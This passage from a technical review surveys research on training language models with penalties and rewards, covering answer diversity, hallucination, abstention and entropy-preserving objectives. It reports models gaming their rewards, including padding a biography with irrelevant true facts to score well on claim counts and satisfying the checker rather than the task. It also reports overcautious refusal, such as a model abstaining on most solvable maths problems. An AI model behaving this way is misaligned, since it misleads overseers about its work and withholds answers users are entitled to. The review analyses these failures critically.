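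Reward-only training depends more on luck than penalty-only training. A penalty always adds 0.1 to Lisbon's lead, while a reward adds 0.9 if the model wrote Lisbon and subtracts 1.1 if it wrote Kyoto. The change per sample has a standard deviation of about 0.69 with rewards and 0.05 with penalties. With rewards, an early surplus of Lisbons can therefore reinforce itself, as may have happened in the 1-or-2 experiment. Once the useless answers have disappeared, penalty-only training stops, but reward-only training keeps changing the two cities' probabilities at random until one city displaces the other. GRPO makes no update when all the answers in a group are correct, which may be why it lost less variety than reward-only training.

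Gai and colleagues' theory supports this. They prove that a correct answer is more likely to gain probability if it was common in the base model, because the training data are more likely to include it. They also describe a second bias, in which an answer's gain is proportional to its original probability. Proportional gains leave the ratio between correct answers unchanged, so the loss of variety among correct answers comes from chance in which ones the model samples.

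No one has yet tested whether noise accounts for most of the gap in Zhu and colleagues' results. Their training made four updates on each batch, so the later ones used slightly outdated samples, and it limited large changes in probability. Both break the exact equality between the two versions. If noise is the main cause, repeating reward-only training with many more solutions per problem should preserve more of the model's variety.

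### Where penalties alone run out

Performance declined noticeably when Zhu and colleagues continued penalty-only training for hundreds of steps. Their remedy, Weighted-REINFORCE, keeps the full penalties but multiplies the rewards for correct answers by 0.1. If six of eight solutions are correct, the rewards add up to 0.6 and the penalties to 2. The trained model solved 76.6% of MATH problems with one attempt, level with the best of the other methods, and 96.7% with 256 attempts. On AIME 2025 it solved 10.6% and 56.7%. Its performance did not show the same decline over long training, so a small amount of reward seems to stabilise the model without greatly reducing its variety.

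Punishing wrong answers can help only if the model already gives the right answer some probability, because a penalty doesn't show the model what the right answer is. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so ruling out one wrong answer leaves 999 possibilities. A model with no idea how to solve the problem could receive many penalties without getting closer to the right answer.

The checker has to be reliable too. Rewarding right answers and punishing wrong ones both raise the model's chance of passing the check, so if the checker rejects correct solutions in an unusual format, the model learns to avoid that format. Zhu and colleagues focused on Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, and note that other model families may respond differently.

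### Penalties on steps that were right

A penalty applies to every token in a wrong solution, even though most of its steps may also appear in correct solutions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ResRL* that stronger penalties make this problem worse. They tested Weighted-REINFORCE on three sizes of Qwen3, so this is a partial replication within the same model family. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across six mathematics tests, with 16 attempts at each problem.

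| Model | Before training | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

Weighted-REINFORCE clearly beat GRPO on two of the models and was slightly behind on the third, Qwen3-4B. It improved Qwen3-4B's competition results but lowered its score on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, from 36.9% before training to 33.5%.

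The penalty-heavy baseline's success on mathematics problems did not fully carry over to programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, it solved 32.8% on average, compared with 39.5% for GRPO and 30.5% before training. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 52.3%, still behind GRPO's 55.1%. However, it earned a higher rating than GRPO on problems from Codeforces, a competition site.

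ResRL reduces the penalty on tokens in wrong solutions that resemble tokens in correct ones. For each problem, it finds the few directions in which the internal representations of tokens from correct solutions vary most. It then measures how much of the representation of each token in a wrong solution lies outside those directions, and gives a larger penalty when this remainder is larger. Suppose each representation has three numbers and the correct solutions vary only in the first two. A token from a wrong solution at (3, 1, 0) has no remainder and gets the smallest penalty, while one at (1, 0, 4) has a large remainder and gets nearly the full penalty.

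On Qwen3-4B, ResRL raised the average score from 52.1% under Weighted-REINFORCE to 57.0%, a relative gain of 9.4%. Lin and colleagues also report that pass@128 rose by 7.0% on average, so the more selective penalties did not reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. ResRL also adjusts rewards for length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparing shared steps.

### Problems the model always gets wrong

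GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every solution is wrong, because each solution's reward minus the group average is zero. Penalty-only training still updates the model on such groups, but it penalizes all the solutions equally.

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in a model's wrong solutions that it was close to solving a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024 problems and recorded its uncertainty about each next token. Shortly before the model first solved a problem, it tended to be more uncertain near the beginning of its wrong solutions. On problems that stayed unsolved, it committed to an approach sooner.

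Their method applies only when every solution in a group is wrong. For each solution, it divides the average number of plausible next tokens in the first fifth of the text by the average over the whole text. If the model averaged three plausible tokens in the first fifth and two overall, the ratio is 1.5. Solutions with higher ratios get stronger penalties. They argue that a model is easier to redirect where it had more plausible next tokens. Pass@256 rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 (about three problems) and 6.6 points on AIME 2025 (about two).

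The evidence that early uncertainty helps a model solve new problems is weak. The researchers compared two continuations of the same training run. The one with more early uncertainty solved an average of 120 previously unsolved training problems, and the other solved 117.67. Early uncertainty may indicate that a problem is within the model's reach without helping the model solve it.

### High entropy without variety

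Penalties keep entropy high, but high entropy can mean that a model is breaking down. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) studied a common cause in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. Developers often draw training answers from a truncated version of the model, such as one limited to the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If they then update the model as though the answers came from its full distribution, they introduce a hidden bias into training.

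Adding a constant c to every reward should make no difference on average. With truncated sampling, it changes the scores by

$$\Delta z = \eta\, c\,(\mu - \pi)$$

where μ is the truncated distribution, π the model's own and η the step size. Suppose the model gives Lisbon 0.6, Kyoto 0.3 and Lima 0.1, and sampling leaves out Lima. The truncated probabilities are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If c is −1, Lisbon's score falls by 0.07 and Kyoto's by 0.03, while Lima's rises by 0.1, although the model never sampled Lima and nobody judged it. In real text, the excluded options include thousands of tokens that make no sense in context, and they all gain.

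Reward-only training gives correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, while penalty-only training subtracts 1 from both, giving 0 and −1. Wang and colleagues' result implies that, under truncated sampling, this shift alone will give penalty-only training higher entropy, even if the extra entropy is useless. Zhu and colleagues describe no truncation during training, so the effect may not apply to their curves, but it could mislead anyone who repeats the experiment with truncated sampling.

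Wang and colleagues trained on both correct and wrong answers and did not test penalties alone. A negative constant can still arise in their setup because wrong answers are often longer. For example, if six correct answers of 100 tokens each have an adjusted reward of +0.5 and two wrong answers of 300 tokens each have −1.5, the rewards average zero over the answers but −0.5 over the tokens.

With truncated sampling and unfinished answers counted as failures, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 45.8% accuracy on held-out problems to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50, while its entropy rose sharply. When the researchers used the same truncated distribution for the update as for sampling, the model reached 69.2% after 100 steps. They also found 55 training systems, reports and recipes that disclosed how they sampled, seven of which had this mismatch between sampling and update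 without a correction.

### Variety among correct solutions

Gai and colleagues designed their method on the principle that only variety among correct solutions is worth protecting. They change each solution's advantage A to

$$A' = \begin{cases} A - \gamma_p \log \pi(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ A + \gamma_n \log \pi(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where π(y) is the solution's probability and γ_p and γ_n are small positive numbers. The logarithm is negative, so rare correct solutions get the largest bonus and rare wrong solutions the largest extra penalty. With γ_p at 0.03 and γ_n at 0.01, a correct solution with a log-probability of −40 gains 1.2 and one at −20 gains 0.6. Wrong solutions with the same log-probabilities lose an extra 0.4 and 0.2.

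The full method, which penalises rare mistakes more heavily and adds a bonus for correct solutions, beat a version with only the bonus at every k. The heavier penalty seems likely to cause a squeezing effect, in which rejecting unlikely answers makes the most likely answer even more likely, but any squeezing did not outweigh the benefit. Across several models, including Ministral-8B, which is not a Qwen model, the full method improved on GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points with one attempt and by 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64. The comparison with GRPO tests rewards and penalties together rather than penalties alone.

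The same study shows why raising entropy across all answers gives inconsistent results. When a problem has few correct solutions, most of the added variety consists of mistakes. On Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, problems had an average of 15.7 correct solutions, and a general entropy bonus raised pass@8 by 3.4%. On logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 solutions, the bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0%.

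*The Illusion of Diversity* turns this into a measure called effective entropy:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$$

Wrong answers contribute nothing to effective entropy, but the measure still mixes variety with accuracy. If a model has two equally likely correct answers, effective entropy is 0.30 when their combined probability is 10% and 0.69 when it is 50%, though the variety among correct answers is the same.

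In a more direct test in the same work, the researchers added effective entropy to GRPO's objective for a 7-billion-parameter model. They took 441 problems that both this model and an ordinary GRPO model had solved at least eight times, and grouped eight correct solutions per problem from each model by mathematical approach. The GRPO model used an average of 2.31 approaches per problem, and the effective-entropy model used 2.68. The most common approach accounted for 68% of the GRPO model's solutions and 61% of the effective-entropy model's. Average accuracy on six tests also rose with effective entropy, from 58.9% to 61.1%.

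Zhu and colleagues did not count approaches in this way. Their Pass@256 results show that penalty-only training preserved the model's ability to find at least one correct solution, and their entropy results show that its word choice stayed varied. Neither result shows how many different correct methods the model used for a problem it could already solve.

### Answers with no right or wrong

For most open-ended questions, no program can mark an answer wrong. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the experiment to medical questions by scoring several answers to each question and treating those below the group's average as negative. This method can penalize a good answer because others scored higher, as can happen in a preference pair.

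They trained Qwen3-8B either only on rewarded answers or only on penalized ones. As in mathematics, reward-only training lowered entropy quickly and penalty-only training kept it high. But on one of the two test sets, a language model judge gave the penalty-only answers a quality score of 0.544, against 0.649 for GRPO and 0.783 for reward-only training. On the other set, the scores were closer, at 0.702 for penalty-only training, 0.744 for GRPO and 0.738 for reward-only training. Penalties alone worked less well here than in mathematics, perhaps because avoiding a below-average answer teaches the model little about writing a good one.

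The researchers then kept the penalties at full strength and varied the weight of the rewards. The table gives the overlap in wording with a reference answer, from 0 to 1.

| Weight of rewards | Overlap with reference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.327 |
| 0.05 | 0.263 |
| 0.1 | 0.322 |
| 0.2 | 0.337 |
| 1 | 0.301 |
| 5 | 0.302 |

Zeng and colleagues' results are too noisy to support an exact ratio of penalty weight to reward weight, which they conclude should be about five to one. A weight of 0.05 did much worse than either 0 or 0.1, which is hard to explain except by chance. They also report GRPO's overlap on the same test as 0.312 in one comparison and 0.301 in another.

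Their own method, EAPO, replaces the fixed ratio. It multiplies the weight of the rewards by the model's current entropy divided by its entropy at the start of training, within set limits. If entropy falls to half its starting value, the rewards count half as much. If entropy rises, they count more, which should protect against the breakdown that penalties can cause. According to the abstract, EAPO gives better diversity and stability than fixed weights.

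In the experiments with fixed weights, Zeng and colleagues treat both entropy and overlap with the reference answer as evidence of diversity. But a model that repeated the reference word for word would get a perfect overlap score with no variety, and the training reward already included that score.

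## Does negative feedback reduce hallucination, and what does the model stop saying?

A program can check a mathematics answer against one number, but a biography may contain fifty claims, and its error rate can fall even if the model has learned nothing new. Suppose a model says that Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge opened in 1970, but the correct year is 1966. Training could remove the error in three ways: the model could correct the date, withhold it by leaving it out or answering "I don't know", or replace it with something safer, such as the true statement that the bridge crosses the Tagus.

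Correcting a false claim, withholding it, and replacing it with a safer true claim all lower the error rate, but only correction answers the question. Researchers usually count the correct and incorrect claims in each answer. These counts help detect withholding, which removes a false claim without adding a true one. They cannot distinguish a correction from a safer substitute, because both replace one false claim with one true claim.

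### Preferring the more accurate answer

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) built preference pairs about facts without human labels. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and answered questions about 150 medical conditions. GPT-3.5 split each answer into individual claims, and a smaller model checked them against Wikipedia. Each preference pair consisted of two answers to the same prompt, with the answer that had the larger share of supported claims as the chosen one. Ten biographies of one person therefore gave up to 45 pairs for DPO.

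A second version used no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from the model, and used the share that matched the most common answer as an estimate of truth. The table gives the average number of claims in biographies of people not in the training set.

| Model and training | Correct | Incorrect | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, SFT | 13.8 | 12.2 | 43.2% |
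| Llama 1, DPO scored by Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 18.8% |
| Llama 1, DPO scored by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 21.7% |
| Llama 2, SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 29.9% |
| Llama 2, DPO scored by Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 10.5% |
| Llama 2, DPO scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 15.4% |
| Llama-2-Chat, an RLHF version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25.2% |

With Wikipedia scoring, Llama 1 made 8.4 fewer false claims per biography but only 1.0 more true ones, so it dropped most of those false claims without replacing them with true ones. Llama 2 gained more true claims than it lost false ones. With confidence scoring, Llama 1 lost about one true claim for every three false ones. Human fact-checkers confirmed Llama 1's improvement under Wikipedia scoring, rating 58% of the claims in its biographies accurate before DPO and 85% after.

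The style also narrowed. GPT-4 judged Llama 1's answers less conversational than the SFT model's in 77.5% of 40 comparisons, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. Because the people were all well known, the results provide little evidence about obscure subjects.

Rejecting the less accurate answer can also increase hallucination. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot experiment in which the chosen biographies came from a Llama 2 model that could consult retrieved documents, and the rejected ones came from the same model without documents. The chosen biographies were clearly more accurate, but DPO on these pairs raised errors from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography and lowered correct facts from 13.5 to 12.7. The model had learned to write with the detail of a system that could look things up, although it could not. When both answers came from the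 model without documents, DPO lowered errors slightly, from 21.8 to 20.7, and raised correct facts from 13.4 to 15.4.

Lin and colleagues then designed a training procedure around this finding. For prompts that call for facts, SFT uses the base model's own answers instead of human ones. DPO then uses two sets of answer pairs, one ranked by how well each answer follows the instruction and the other by the share of its claims that are true. The table gives results for biographies written by Llama 2 70B, along with win rates on general requests, as judged by GPT-4.

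| Training | Correct | Incorrect | Win rate against standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Standard SFT, DPO on factual pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Standard DPO made answers longer, and the extra length contained more errors than correct facts. Training on factual pairs alone reduced errors, but the model also stated fewer correct facts and lost more comparisons on general requests. FLAME produced more correct facts and fewer errors than standard DPO, but still made more errors per biography than the standard SFT model did before any preference training.

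The evidence on rare subjects comes from two examples. For Marianne McAndrew, whom Lin and colleagues class as a rare name, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the model with factual training wrote a shorter one. For Ji Sung, a more common name, both models wrote detailed, mostly correct biographies. This is consistent with the model withholding what it is unlikely to get right, but two people are too few to show how many true facts about rare subjects it also withheld.

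### Why right-or-wrong marks reward guessing

When a prompt asks for a single fact, the model cannot leave out a doubtful detail and still answer, so it must either state the fact or abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a model has a one-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday, the guess earns 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined use right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining.

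A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With c = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with c = 9 it is 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

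Suppose a test has 60 questions on which a model is right 95% of the time and 40 on which it is right 30% of the time. The table compares answering all 100 questions with answering only the 60 that the model usually gets right.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score at c = 0 | Score at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69 | −24 |
| Answer only the first 60 | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

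The first strategy scores higher under right-or-wrong grading, and the second scores higher under the penalty. However, the second strategy withholds 12 right answers along with 28 wrong ones. If the model knew its own confidence better, it could withhold fewer right answers, but if it cannot tell the 12 from the 28, any rule that removes the errors also removes the right answers. Complete silence always scores 0, so it is not the best strategy under either rule.

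Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in each question. One objection is that the right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose may do far more harm than a wrong quiz answer. They reply that if the question states the threshold, even an arbitrary one, a single model can adjust to each threshold and do well at all of them. If the threshold is unstated, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others.

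Models with web search still sometimes need to abstain because searches can fail, and right-or-wrong grading then rewards a guess instead. The lower bound on hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies only to calibrated models, so it does not establish the broader claim some have made that hallucination is inevitable for any language model. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that avoids errors by answering from a fixed database, doing sums with a calculator, and otherwise replying "I don't know".

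They concede that the three categories are too coarse. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about a birthday, but it is neither a full answer nor an abstention. A long biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just as an entirely invented biography does.

A larger gap is that the paper does not train models under different grading rules. It proves that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but it does not show how much hallucination the grading causes. The threshold also helps only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements, which show that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it.

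### What reinforcement learning does to refusals

The reward in RLVR is a right-or-wrong grade, so by this argument, training on it should make models stop abstaining. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested this on competition mathematics problems that a language model, o3-mini, had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. Every prompt told the model being tested to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

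After ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable problems, none of the four models Song and colleagues trained refused more than 2% of unanswerable problems. Every model had refused more often before training, and some refusal rates fell by more than 80%. Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, where only a refusal earned the reward. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage after ordinary training and the second is the percentage after training with the unanswerable problems.

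| Model | Refused unanswerable mathematics | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Solved GSM8K | Solved AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

The three larger models learned to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems, and this carried over to factual questions such as where all aliens are located. They also solved somewhat fewer answerable problems. Wrongful refusals may explain part of that drop, but not all of it. The smallest model's score on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, also fell by ten points, although it still refused almost none of the unanswerable problems.

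The reward can encourage wrongful refusals. Suppose a model cannot tell whether a problem is solvable, and 10% of problems are not. Refusing gets an average reward of 0.1, while attempting an answer gets 0.9 times the chance of solving a solvable problem. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever that chance is below about 11%, even though 90% of the problems are solvable. Some training labels may also have been wrong, since a manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes had not produced a proper unanswerable problem.

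The model refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. The experiment does not show how many answerable factual questions the model wrongly refused, because all five answerable test sets were mathematical.

### A separate reward for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison missing from the guessing argument by training models with GRPO under two reward schemes. The two-way scheme gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way scheme was the same except that "I don't know" scored 0.

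GRPO updates a model only when rewards differ within a group. If one sampled answer is wrong and the other is "I don't know", the two-way scheme gives both −1, so the model learns nothing. Under the three-way scheme, the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If another answer in the group is right, the abstention can fall below average and become less likely. The three-way scheme can teach a model to abstain on some questions and answer others.

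The models were trained on one set of factual questions and tested on that set and three others, with or without retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives average percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| No | Two-way | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| No | Three-way | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Yes | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
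| Yes | Two-way | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Yes | Three-way | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Without documents, penalizing wrong answers under the two-way scheme increased hallucination because it left the model no better option than guessing. Abstentions fell from 14.8% of answers to zero, while right answers rose by 4.6 points and wrong answers by 10.2.

Without documents, the three-way scheme cut wrong answers by 32.6 points, but right answers also fell slightly, so on balance the drop in wrong answers came from the model withholding answers. With documents, wrong answers fell by 35.3 points and right answers rose by 6.7, so corrections could account for about a fifth of the drop.

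The balance was different for questions that compare two named things, such as which is larger. Wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%. When there are only two options, rejecting the wrong one also identifies the right one.

Wei and colleagues say that their method makes models abstain only when they lack knowledge. That goes too far, since similar models answered more questions correctly after two-way training. A cautious model is most likely to lose right answers on hard questions. On MuSiQue, where questions require several steps, Llama with documents answered 26.1% correctly after two-way training and 15.0% after three-way training. Without documents, three-way training reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's errors on MuSiQue from 76.7% before training to 5.3%, but it also reduced right answers from 7.9%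 to 3.6%.

The researchers also varied a, the reward for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above (1 + a)/2, so their three settings correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. These results are for Llama when it was given documents and tested on the dataset it was trained on.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
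|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed 7.5 points of errors but only 1.1 points of right answers. Raising it again to 75% removed 3.6 points of errors and 6.1 points of right answers. Whether that second step is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, but it makes the model answer fewer questions.

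Teaching abstention only by example can do much more to narrow the range of questions a model answers. In one test, a method called R-Tuning used SFT to train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had failed to answer correctly in any of 256 attempts. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the model then abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. SFT did not penalize unnecessary abstentions, whereas the three-way reward made abstentions less likely whenever enough of the other sampled answers were right. In this case, negative feedback on abstentions seems to have kept the model answering a wider range of questions.

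### Safer facts in place of an answer

Long answers give a model more ways to avoid errors. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before writing long factual answers. In early experiments, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. Its answer described him as an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and continued with a long series of correct facts about immigration law. This answer would score very well on a count of correct claims, though few of them are about Wildes.

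To discourage such padding, they gave each answer the reward

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

where T is the number of claims, F is the number that a web search supports, and B is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. The weights λ and μ set the importance of the last two.

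Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, 9 of them true, and a long answer makes 40, 30 of them true. Leaving relevance aside, the short answer scores 0.84 and the long one 0.77 when λ is 0.01. When λ is 0.1, the long answer scores higher, 1.08 to 1.05, despite its ten errors. The table gives the averages over six sets of prompts.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against original |
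|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

On facts alone, the reward for accuracy and detail was the best of the low-error options. The model trained with it made 63% more supported claims than the original model and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. But the judge preferred the original model's answers in most comparisons, and Chen and colleagues found that the trained model had added general statements with little relevance to the question. Rewarding relevance removed much of this padding. The resulting model still made only about half as many errors as the original, and it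 stated 23% more supported facts.

DPO handled the problem less well. After SFT and DPO on pairs chosen for accuracy, 67.8% of claims were supported, almost the same as with reinforcement learning for accuracy and relevance, but the win rate was only 37.8%. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, and DPO can learn to shorten everything, so the researchers matched the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, but a model can still fill the same length with safer facts.

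No human checked these results, and training and evaluation used the same kind of claim-checking system. A relevance judge also evaluates only one answer from the trained model at a time, so it can penalise a digression into immigration law but would miss it if the model now began every biography with the same three safe facts.

Other papers add different safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards the final answer and also each sentence of the reasoning that the evidence supports, so a wrong conclusion need not count equally against every true statement before it.

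### Accuracy and variety in the same models

Counts of facts and abstentions measure how much a model says in one answer, not how much its answers to the same prompt differ. Few studies seem to measure both hallucination and variety across samples in the same trained models. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures both output diversity and correctness on factual tasks, but supervised fine-tuning uses no rejected answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, but the training they studied combined many goals and did not isolate factual feedback. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) reports 25.6% less hallucination, but its method targets correlated errors in a model's internal representations, not variety among its answers.

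Wei and colleagues found that, before training, taking the majority answer from more samples made Llama more accurate and reduced its hallucinations. Voting helped less after SFT or two-way reinforcement learning. This is indirect evidence of reduced diversity, since the samples could have become more alike or the remaining errors could have become more consistent.

Penalties for errors may also favour stock answers. Suppose training includes many prompts of the form "Name a city in this country", and the model is right 99% of the time when it names the capital and 80% of the time when it names a smaller city. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, naming capitals earns 0.19 more on average. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, naming capitals earns an average of 0.96 and naming smaller cities 0.20, a difference of 0.76. In general, a penalty of c points multiplies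 the difference by 1 + c.

Both habits still get more reward than "I don't know", and 80% is above the 75% threshold, so answering is the right choice under the rule. But the threshold doesn't affect which of several right answers the model gives. Under the KL-penalised optimum, probability depends exponentially on differences in reward, so a fourfold increase in the gap could nearly eliminate the smaller cities from the model's answers. The model would make fewer errors, refuse no more often, and give just as many facts per answer. To detect the loss, someone would have to ask the same question many times and count the different correct cities.

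## Which training objectives keep variety while still rejecting bad answers?

Under the usual KL-penalised objective, one good answer can take most of the probability from other good answers because its reward is slightly higher. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the penalty, which answers are rejected, the reward or the training data. These methods differ in how variety is defined and in whether the answers they add are as good as the ones they replace.

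### A penalty that reproduces the raters' split

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the probabilities they want and work back to the penalty. If 55 of 100 raters prefer Lisbon to Kyoto, they want the model to recommend Lisbon 55% of the time. For any number of answers, their target is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

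where r is the reward. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers y.

Suppose training maximises the average of r(y) + P(π(y)), where P is an unknown function of the answer's own probability. At the maximum, r + P(π) + πP′(π) must have the same value for every answer. Under the target, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this shows that the derivative of πP(π) is −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

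$$P(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constants don't affect which model is best, because they add the same average amount for every model. That leaves −log π, whose average is the entropy. So reward plus entropy, equally weighted and with no reference model, is the only objective of this form that reproduces the raters' preferences.

In the two-city example, let Kyoto's reward be 0 and Lisbon's be log(55/45), or about 0.20. A model that always recommends Lisbon scores 0.20 on this objective, an even split scores 0.793, and a 55–45 split in Lisbon's favor scores the maximum, 0.799. With an ordinary KL penalty at β = 0.05 and an evenly split reference model, the same preferences led to Lisbon being recommended 98% of the time. If β were 1 and the reference model favored Lisbon 60–40, the KL penalty would still produce a 65–35 split.

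This objective's weakness is that it gives some probability to every possible string. A nonsense string with a reward 10 points below that of a good answer is only 0.000045 times as likely as the good answer, but a million such strings together are 45 times as likely. When Xiao and colleagues used this objective to train OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF, and it no longer wrote natural sentences.

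Their remedy applies the new penalty only to answers whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. They tested it by comparing each model's relative probabilities for two answers with the reward model's preferences. The average divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. That is still a large mismatch, since a model that always picked one of two equally preferred answers would have a divergence of 0.69. Length may explain part of the mismatch, because every extra token lowers the probability of an answer's exact text. A model can therefore give a short answer a much higher probability than a long one without being more likely to recommend what the short answer recommends.

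### Other divergences

A less drastic change keeps the reference model but replaces the KL divergence. For a broad family called f-divergences, the best model has the form

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; h\!\left(\frac{R(y) - \Lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where Λ makes the probabilities sum to one and h is an increasing function that depends on the divergence. For the usual KL penalty, h is the exponential function, and other choices can make probability rise less steeply with reward. But two answers with equal rewards always keep the ratio they had in the reference model. This is why Xiao and colleagues argue that no divergence in the family removes the reference model's bias.

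The choice of divergence can still matter in practice. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises 2023 experiments by Wang and colleagues, who trained models with DPO under several divergences. The usual reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the least diversity, while forward KL gave the most diversity but lower accuracy.

### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

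The KL penalty combines two terms. One rewards the model for having high entropy, and the other penalises it for writing text that the reference model finds unlikely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each term its own weight, α for entropy and β for the reference model. The best model is then

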